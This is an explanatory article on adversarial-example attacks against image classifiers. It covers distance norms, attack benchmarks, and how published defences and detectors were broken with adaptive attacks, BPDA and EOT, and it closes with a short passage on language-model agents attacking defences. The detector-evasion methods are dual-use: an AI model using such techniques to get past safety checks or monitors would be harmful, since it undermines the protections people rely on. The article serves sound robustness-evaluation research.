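|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| C&W L2, confidence κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| PGD, best ε | 68.5% | 188 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| PGD without a random start, best ε | 75.1% | 145 | 7.4 | 0.92 |

Changing every pixel by 0.3 would give an L1 distance of 235 and an L2 distance of 8.4. By those measures, the changes in the EAD examples were no larger than those the network had been trained to resist, but they were concentrated in fewer pixels.

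The experiment shows that an L∞ defence can leave a network vulnerable to L1 and L2 attacks. It does not directly test the 2017 advice, because the C&W L2 attack also succeeded. EAD's advantage was larger at lower confidence. In untargeted attacks with κ = 10, EAD succeeded on 39.9% of the digits and C&W on 4.9%.

Two later studies of the same kind of MNIST network provide a better test. Brendel and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 4.79 with the C&W attack, while Pintor and colleagues needed to change a median of only 8 or 9 pixels with later L0 attacks. Changing nine pixels can't produce an L2 distance above 3. The two groups may have used different digits, but the C&W L2 attack clearly missed sparse changes that were also smaller in L2.

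Training with a larger L∞ budget didn't solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with budgets from 0.1 to 1. It learned normally with budgets up to 0.3, where its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.2%. With budgets of 0.4 or more, accuracy fell to about 11%, which is what a network gets by labelling every digit a 1.

### Do these distances match what people see?

Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L∞ because most existing work did, and they left the search for a better distance to others. L2 distance can be large even when a person would hardly notice the change. For example, if a vertical white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall in an MNIST digit moves one pixel to the right, twenty pixels turn black and twenty turn white. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, which is more than three times the C&W attack's mean distance for an average target.

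Adversarial examples with a large L∞ distance can also look better than those with a small one. Sharma and Chen argue that PGD examples at $\epsilon = 0.3$ have obvious noise all over the digit, while EAD examples with an average L∞ distance of about 0.8 look cleaner. They judged this from example pictures and did not ask participants to compare them, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

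The best argument for these distances is practical. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) write in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that norm limits allow reproducible comparisons between attacks and models. They are also quick to compute and have simple projections. A small enough change under any of these distances is invisible, so a network that fails on such changes has a real fault, even if the distance doesn't account for other changes that people wouldn't notice.

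This argument gets weaker as budgets grow. It works for a change of one or two levels per value, but not for 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, where the noise is visible. It also doesn't cover rotations, shifts or changes in meaning. Shirian and colleagues list several alternatives from earlier work, including learned perceptual distances and spatial transformations. A learned distance such as LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it may well share some of the faults that adversarial examples exploit.

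The four norms therefore seem reasonable for comparing attacks and testing robustness to small changes, but they're a poor basis for claims about every change a person would fail to notice.

### L1 attacks with a limit on each change

A fixed L1 distance says little about how an adversarial change looks. A total change of 4 can mean four pixels switched from black to white or 1,020 values moved by one level each. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested how much L1 attacks depend on the large changes. They kept the L1 budget $B$ and added a cap $c$ on each value:

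$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B \qquad |\delta_i| \le c \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

They ran three untargeted attacks on six ordinary networks, giving 18 settings. The attacks were the L1 versions of APGD and FMN, and SLIDE, an L1 attack that changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. In each setting, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

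In all 18 settings, a cap between 2/255 and 32/255 was enough. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The attacks compensated by spreading the change over more values. Shirian and colleagues measured this spread as $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when exactly $k$ values change by the same amount. It rose by a median of 177%.

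The selection rule excluded anything below 95%, so the 97% figure is less informative than it looks. The more important finding is how tight the caps are. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, for example, APGD's success fell only from 89.0% to 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

When Shirian and colleagues gave an uncapped APGD attack the same L1 distance as the capped attack on the same CIFAR-10 images, its median largest change was 0.306, compared with 0.063 for the capped attack. The capped attacks' smaller largest changes were therefore not simply a result of using less of their L1 budget.

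For ResNet-50, the capped APGD examples also had 68% lower LPIPS and 62% lower DISTS, another learned image distance. No people judged the images, so this doesn't establish that the changes would be harder for people to see.

The distortion cap has to apply throughout the search. On CIFAR-10, clipping FMN examples to 16/255 after the search gave a success rate of only 3.8%, while enforcing the same cap at every step gave 91.9%.

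In one setting, against a vision transformer on ImageNet, a cap of 32/255 raised APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 78.8% of images. A cap only removes possible perturbations, so it could not improve a perfect search. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, and retention figures based on it are probably too high.

Networks trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. Against two networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, APGD met the 95% rule only with no cap on the size of its changes. Unlike ordinary networks, these two had learned to resist small changes to many values, so the attack needed large ones.

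### Robustness curves

A robustness curve avoids choosing a single distance. Let $d_a(x)$ be the distance at which attack $a$ finds an adversarial example for image $x$. It is zero if the network already misclassifies the image, and infinite if the attack fails. The curve is

$$\rho_a(\epsilon) = \text{share of images with } d_a(x) > \epsilon$$

The curve of accuracy under attack, $\rho(\epsilon)$, starts at the network's accuracy on unaltered images, $\rho(0)$, and falls as the distortion limit $\epsilon$ grows. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. Running a minimum-distance attack once on each image yields the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each $\epsilon$.

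The area under the curve up to some limit $\epsilon_0$ has a simple meaning. An image contributes to the curve until $\epsilon$ reaches its distance, so

$$A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \text{mean of } \min\big(d_a(x),\ \epsilon_0\big)$$

The area is therefore a mean distance in which every failure counts as $\epsilon_0$, so an attack can't improve its figure by failing.

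### AttackBench's optimality index

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used this area to compare attacks. For each image they took the smallest distance that any attack in their benchmark had found. These distances give the curve of an imaginary best attack, with area $A_*$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the point where that curve reaches zero. The optimality index of attack $a$ is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}$$

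The paper prints $\rho(\epsilon_0)$ in place of $\rho(0)$, but the explanation makes clear that the term means accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0.

Here is an example with five images:

| Image | Best distance found by any attack | Distance found by attack A |
|---|---|---|
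| 1 | 0 (already misclassified) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | fails |

The network's accuracy is 0.8 and $\epsilon_0$ is 1.1, so the first term is 0.88. The areas are 2.4/5 = 0.48 for the best attack and (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.1)/5 = 0.56 for attack A. The index is (0.88 − 0.56)/(0.88 − 0.48) = 0.80. Averaging only over successes on the correctly classified images would give a mean of 0.57 for attack A and 0.60 for the best attack, so the worse attack would appear better.

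A weakness of the index is that a single very robust image can make $\epsilon_0$ much larger. If the fifth image had a best distance of 10 instead of 1.1, attack A would score 0.986 without improving on any image. Attacks that score close to 100% can therefore still differ noticeably over the distances that matter in practice.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They ran every attack untargeted, with mostly default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark counted the passes itself and kept the closest adversarial example found at any point in the run, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, it searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeded.

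On CIFAR-10, the best average scores were 98.4% for σ-zero under L0, 93.2% for PDPGD (the primal-dual attack) under L1, 92.9% for both DDN and APGD under L2, and 97.6% for targeted APGD under L∞. Researchers who designed σ-zero and DDN also built the benchmark, but they published its code so that others can check the results.

### Where the C&W attacks ranked

The C&W L∞ attack was among the five worst L∞ entries on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5% and a success rate of 86.2%. The C&W L2 attack was in neither the top five nor the bottom five L2 entries, so its score was between about 41% and 91%. Cinà and colleagues ran six L0 implementations, which did not include JSMA or the C&W L0 attack.

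The comparison put the C&W attacks at a disadvantage. The full search in Carlini's code for the L2 attack can take 180,000 passes, but the benchmark allowed only about 2,000. Cinà and colleagues shortened the search for $c$ and the optimisation to fit this limit. The L∞ score also covers the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which lacks the original threshold schedule. The result is fair evidence that the attack is inefficient, but weak evidence of how small its distortions would be with a full search.

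Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project their gradients, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. The C&W attacks instead use Adam, an optimiser with momentum, and attacks using such optimisers ranked near the top only occasionally.

### The same attack in different libraries

The implementation sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, the original L1 version of APGD scored 90.9%, but ART's version scored about 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search for a smaller $\epsilon$ had made much progress. ART's version isn't necessarily wrong and might do well with more passes.

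APGD on ImageNet differed even more:

| APGD on ImageNet | Original code | Adversarial Library |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| L∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% |

Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy, while the second library used the DLR loss by default. Some versions of FAB and the C&W attack also differentiate the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

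The benchmark also revealed bugs. The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashed if the model classified any of the starting images correctly, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN could crash during projection. A paper that names an attack without its library, loss and number of restarts leaves out details that can change the score by 60 points.

### Combining attacks in Adversarial Frontiers

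AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but two mediocre attacks can be useful together if they fail on different images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed choosing combinations of minimum-distance attacks by their joint optimality index. They used 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They chose the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on the other 13.

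The pool had seven attacks: PDPGD, its simpler version PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-distance version of APGD. It did not include the original C&W attacks. The options also included random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The selection started from nothing and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever option raised the average index most per extra pass. It stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

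DDN led AttackBench's L2 ranking but was in none of the L2 combinations, presumably because it found few adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed.

The table compares the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test defences:

| Distance | Defences where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index | Mean index, combination | Mean index, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
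| L1 | 13 | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| L2 | 12 | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| L∞ | 10 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Scionis and colleagues had to construct a robustness curve for AutoAttack, which was not designed to produce one. They ran it at ten values of $\epsilon$ for each defence and joined the results with straight lines. Nine of these values were percentiles of the distances that their own attacks had found. Where the true curve flattens out, the straight lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

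The error could be as large as the differences in the table. Suppose the most robust tenth of the images have distances from 2 to 4, with a mean of 2.5. Beyond $\epsilon = 2$, the area under the true curve is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the area under a straight line from 10% at 2 to zero at 4 is 0.10. If the network's accuracy is 0.8 and the best attack's area is 1.0, the extra 0.05 lowers AutoAttack's index by 0.05/(0.8 × 4 − 1.0), or about 2.3 percentage points.

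Comparing the attacks at the usual perturbation budgets requires no interpolation. At those budgets, the 12,000-pass combinations found robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's or lower on 10 of the 13 defences for L1, all 13 for L2, and 5 for L∞. On average, their figure was 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack's for L1, 1.5 points lower for L2, and 0.2 points higher for L∞. Their L2 advantage therefore looks real, while their L∞ advantage depends on how one scores the curves. AutoAttack used fewer passes, at most about 7,000 per image, but those passes covered only one value of $\epsilon$.

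A score near 100% means that a combination came close to the pool's best results, though closer adversarial examples may still exist. The combinations also had an advantage, since they consist of attacks from the same pool that set the standard.

The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defences that obscure their gradients. AttackBench has the same problem, and one of its five CIFAR-10 networks used the k-winners-take-all defence. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack had done better against that defence than any of the gradient attacks. σ-zero's score of 96.7% on that network compares it only with other gradient attacks.

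### Rankings that change with ε

The robustness curves of two networks can cross, so which network is more robust may depend on $\epsilon$. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten values of $\epsilon$. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as $\epsilon$ changed. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two places.

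Some of these moves may not matter, because several networks have nearly equal accuracy and a few images can change their order. With L∞, the only crossing Scionis and colleagues observed beyond the usual budget was between two ImageNet networks. Most of the L∞ moves must therefore have happened at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images has more influence.

Other crossings involve substantial differences in accuracy. At an L2 distance of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations classified 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together. At larger distances, the second network was more accurate.

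Scionis and colleagues ranked defences without choosing $\epsilon$ by comparing each one with a hypothetical network that has, for each image, the largest distance any of the defences achieved. They divided the area under each defence's curve by the area under the hypothetical network's curve. In the L2 example, the network that was 11 points behind at the usual budget scored 60.4%, slightly higher than the other network's 59.5%.

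This score still reflects a choice to weight every $\epsilon$ equally, up to the point where the imaginary network fails on its last image. A network can gain as much from resisting large, visible changes as from resisting small ones. The left-hand part of the curve is more useful to someone who cares only about invisible changes.

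## How the standard for testing defences changed

At the end of the paper on their three attacks, Carlini and Wagner wrote that anyone who proposes a defence should attack the defended network directly with a powerful attack such as theirs, and should show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network don't transfer to it. Defensive distillation had failed both tests. Many later defences withstood the attacks their designers tried but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Researchers therefore came to expect designers to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

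### A strong attack with default settings

Once software libraries included the C&W attacks, designers of defences could easily meet the demand to test against a powerful attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that testing against iterative optimisation attacks had already become standard practice. A designer could run the L2 attack with its default settings and report that the network had withstood it.

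*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which answers a published checklist for robustness tests item by item, lists the routine C&W attack as adaptive. The only attack on its list that was designed for the defended model is a different one, a learned attack.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that surviving an attack with default settings proves little, because researchers chose those settings by testing the attack on the defences that existed at the time. There is a good chance that the attack will work badly on a new defence with the same settings.

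A defence that trained several networks to disagree with each other shows how much the settings can matter. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 0.01. They had used several attacks, but PGD and two close relatives ran for only 10 iterations. The C&W and EAD attacks ran for 1,000, which is also low for attacks that have to search for $c$. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, mostly by changing PGD's settings:

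| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

Passing the transfer test is also weak evidence of robustness. Two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally, so an adversarial example made for one may fail on the other even if both are equally fragile. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

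### Ten detectors and a new loss for each

After many failed attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge:** the attacker runs the ordinary C&W L2 attack on the classifier and doesn't know that there is a detector.
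- **Perfect knowledge:** the attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and changes the attack's loss to fool both the detector and the classifier.
- **Limited knowledge:** the attacker knows how the designers trained the detector but not its parameters, so the attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker with zero knowledge. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples made with JSMA or the fast gradient sign method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the C&W examples and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

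For the attacker with perfect knowledge, they combined the classifier and the detector into one function. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z(x)$, and the detector's score $D(x)$ is positive when it flags an image. The combined function adds an extra class for flagged images:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

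With logits (5, 9, 2), a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a value of 13.5, which is the highest. A score of −0.5 gives it 4.5, so the second class is highest instead. The C&W attack can therefore use $G$ in place of the logits, and any example that reaches an ordinary target class also gets past the detector. This requires the largest logit to be positive, which it normally is on a confidently classified image. Against a separate detector network on MNIST, the attack always succeeded, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

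The same method failed against a detector based on dropout. This detector runs an image through the network many times, randomly switching off different units each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner used this variation as the detector score in $G$, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variation depends on softmax probabilities, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. They had found the same problem with losses based on probabilities.

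They then dropped $G$ and changed the loss instead. They fixed $K$ copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and added up the usual C&W loss $\ell$ over the copies:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all the copies predict the target class, their predictions hardly vary and the detector does not flag the input. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at their first loss function, the detector would have looked fairly effective.

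The table gives mean L2 distances for five of the detectors under attacks with perfect knowledge:

| Detector | Dataset | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

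The density detector flags images whose internal representation in the network is unlike that of the training images. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from. Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST images being almost always black. Ordinary attacks brighten those pixels slightly, but an attacker can evade the detector by leaving them unchanged.

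Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. It increased the distance an attack needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, but they still judged the changes imperceptible.

Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, to show how weak some detectors were. Other researchers later cited the paper to justify running only that test. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues discourage citing the paper for that purpose.

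### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

A defence causes gradient masking if it makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues looked for it in nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking that followed from their design, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

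Some of these defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero, while raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network to compute its output, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. For digit $k$ of the ten-level code, the approximation is $\min(\max(x - k/10,\ 0),\ 1)$. Athalye and colleagues write that rounding this value down gives the true digit, but it should be rounded up. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, which uses the approximation only for gradients. If a defence cleans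 up the image and returns something similar, the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

Thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 0.031, and 80% when combined with adversarial training. Under BPDA these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training, without the encoding, kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The likely reason is that the network with the encoding was trained on examples from its designers' own, weaker attack.

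The original results already suggested that the designers' white-box attack was too weak. It had left the accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced it to 67%. An attacker who can see the whole network should do at least as well as one who can't.

Other defences used randomness. One resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and added a random border before classifying it. The gradient for one size and border is little help in attacking another, so Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random sizes and borders, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The designers' strongest attack had left 32.8% of images correctly classified, and they had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the figure to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network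 misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

A defence can also make gradients vanish or explode by running a long calculation on every image before classifying it. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, had a reported robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 9%. BPDA only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST, where it worked on 45% of the images.

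The two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept over 70% accuracy at a distance of 0.015. The other, cascade adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at that distance, but its designers had tested it properly, with a C&W attack, and a weaker attack would probably have produced a higher figure.

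### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded to these failures by changing their tests. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed that every one was substantially less robust than claimed.

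They didn't need new techniques to do it. Most of the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence, reused without thinking about what was different this time. Here are five of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Earlier robust accuracy | After the new attack | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss based on distances to class centres | 24% | under 0.5% | the attack minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre |
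| Three networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% (ε = 0.031) | PGD on the networks' averaged probabilities |
| Mixing each image with others | about 57% | 43.9% | gradients through the whole mixing step |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | C&W margin loss, without unstable final steps |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | gradients estimated over a wider area |

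The new attack removed nearly all of the robustness that mixing had supposedly added. The defence's accuracy stayed above zero because the underlying network was adversarially trained and had 42.5% robust accuracy without mixing.

An existing attack was enough to defeat one MNIST defence, which compressed each image before classifying it. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels, but they had made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then compressed them. Tramèr and colleagues ran the C&W L0 attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

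### Error-correcting codes: from 57% to under 5%

Verma and Swami (2019) proposed one of these defences in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. The defence gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate classifier for each digit. The prediction is the class whose codeword is closest to the classifiers' outputs. If "car" is 0011 and "dog" is 0101, then the outputs (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8) have a squared distance of 1.50 from "car" and 0.10 from "dog", so the prediction is "dog". To change the prediction, an attacker has to fool several classifiers at once, each trained on a different task.

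Verma and Swami also claimed that their method was fast and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 they reported 57% robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.031. The NeurIPS meta-review (2019) called the results very promising, especially those for CIFAR-10.

The defence had survived gradient attacks on the cross-entropy loss at a range of distances. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the distance grew, which Verma and Swami took as evidence that it didn't rely on gradient masking. But its measured accuracy was still almost 40% at a distance of 0.5. The true robust accuracy at that distance is at most 10% with ten equally common classes, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey.

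Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each classifier's score $z$ went through a sigmoid, $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The code then combined the outputs, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. Rounding in these steps erases the gradient. When $z = 20$, for example, the sigmoid is about $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$, which a 32-bit number stores as exactly 1. The sigmoid's slope is $s(1-s)$, so the computed slope is zero.

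The new attack removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the C&W margin loss. PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Three more changes reduced it to below 5%: the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran five times per class from different random starts, and counted a success at any of its 100 steps instead of only the last.

By then the margin loss was several years old, but running a C&W attack from a library might not have helped. It would probably have treated the scores after the sigmoids and the logarithm as the logits, so no useful gradient would have reached the image. Someone had to read the code to find where to apply the loss.

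### k-winners-take-all: a defence meant to spoil gradients

K-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose, while most defences do so by accident. In each layer, the network keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down.

The defence's designers tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, with the C&W and DeepFool attacks, and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy. The C&W and DeepFool attacks minimise L2 distance, while the robustness claim was about L∞ distance, so they should have left far more images correctly classified than the L∞ attacks did. Accuracy under the two kinds of attack often differed by only a few percentage points, which suggested that the L∞ attacks weren't working properly.

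Suppose the loss jumps up by 0.003 every time the image moves by 0.001, and falls at a rate of 1 between jumps. The gradient is then −1 almost everywhere, but over longer distances the loss rises at an average rate of 2, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the image in the wrong direction.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random points around the current image, spread by about 8/255 per pixel value. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and the ordinary network's from 13.1% to 0%.

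Their formula averages ordinary gradients at those points, but the text describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss. The text is probably right, because averaging the gradients in the example above would still give −1.

### Checks and what they reveal

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues begin with the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. It has to be precise enough for an experiment to refute the claim that the defence is robust. Researchers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to work out from the network's answers, such as new random numbers drawn for each image.

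Attackers also have to respect a defence's threat model. Sharma and Chen's examples had a large L∞ distance, so they revealed something useful about Mądry's network but did not break its defence, which had claimed robustness only to small L∞ changes.

Many of the recommended checks compare two results that should come out in a known order. If they come out the other way round, the attack has a fault. The first five in this table come from Athalye and colleagues, and the next three from the re-evaluations by Tramèr and colleagues:

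| Check | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one-step and iterative attacks | the one-step attack does better | the iterative attack is stuck |
| Compare black-box and white-box attacks | the attacker who knows less does better | masked gradients |
| Remove the distance limit | the attack still fails on some images | the search is broken |
| Try 100,000 random changes per image | they succeed where gradient attacks fail | misleading gradients |
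| Increase ε | success hardly rises | masked gradients |
| Add iterations and repeat runs | accuracy keeps falling | the attack had not converged |
| Compare the adaptive attack with one that ignores the defence | the results are almost the same | a poorly adapted attack |
| Classify the same unaltered image many times | the label sometimes changes | unstable predictions |
| Inspect every image along the search path | an adversarial image appears but the attack reports failure | the code returns only the last image |

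The last check is from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which separates problems with the loss from problems with the optimisation. The paper found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the final image even when an earlier one had succeeded. Its indicator for this fault is 1 if the search passed through an adversarial example but ended on an image that isn't one, and 0 otherwise.

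AutoAttack has a related problem. It returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is reasonable in a direct test, but in a transfer test the tester then tries unaltered images on the second network and counts them as failed attacks.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy can together reduce accuracy to 0% if they succeed on different images.

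A defence can pass all of these checks and still fail later. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of gradient masking may not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues say that their guidelines can't specify how to run every evaluation.

### Adaptive attacks or a fixed suite

An adaptive attack is the stronger test, but it's hard to standardise. Its result depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it, so two defences tested with different adaptive attacks can't be ranked by their robust accuracy. Designers often test their own defences, and they have good reason to stop once the first few attacks have failed. Carlini and colleagues ask them to take the attacker's role at that point and try as hard as possible to show that their defence doesn't work.

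A fixed suite such as AutoAttack gives comparable numbers with little effort and is still in routine use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper on how networks leak their training data, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network to measure robustness. It describes AutoAttack's popularity as a response to the 2019 guidelines, citing the suite's fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But the guidelines' main requirement was that attacks be adapted to the defence, which a suite with fixed settings can't do.

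AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% robust accuracy, while an adaptive attack left it with 0.16%. The two tests may have used slightly different versions of the defence, and the adaptive attack used far more computation, about two million evaluations per image. But on Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack almost matched a much longer search. A fixed suite therefore seems reliable for networks whose gradients work normally, and much less reliable for unusual defences.

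Designers can also overfit to a fixed suite of attacks, even without meaning to. If they try twenty versions of a defence and publish the one with the highest score, they may partly be choosing the version on which the suite happens to fail. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score could reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

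The attacks also need checking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many comparisons of attacks still use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Their AttackBench ranking is meant to help researchers choose a reliable implementation before testing a defence. This would prevent many of the faults in default attacks, but not those caused by the defence itself.

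The sensible order, in line with Croce and Hein's own advice, is to run a fixed suite of attacks first and then design an adaptive attack for each defence that passes. A defence that fails the suite needs no further testing.

### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the failure of fixed strategies, because a program that could read a paper and its code, form a hypothesis and rewrite the attack's loss function would not be limited to one. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language-model agents can attack published defences this way.

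Language models are also harder to test for robustness than image classifiers, as Rando and colleagues argued in 2025. A test of an image classifier has a correct label, a distance limit and pixels that an attack can change gradually. With text, there is no equally natural measure of a small change, an attacker has to replace whole words or parts of words, and people may disagree about whether a response counts as a failure. Many of the checks above are therefore hard to apply to language models, because they depend on a clear definition of success and a limit that the tester can raise or remove.
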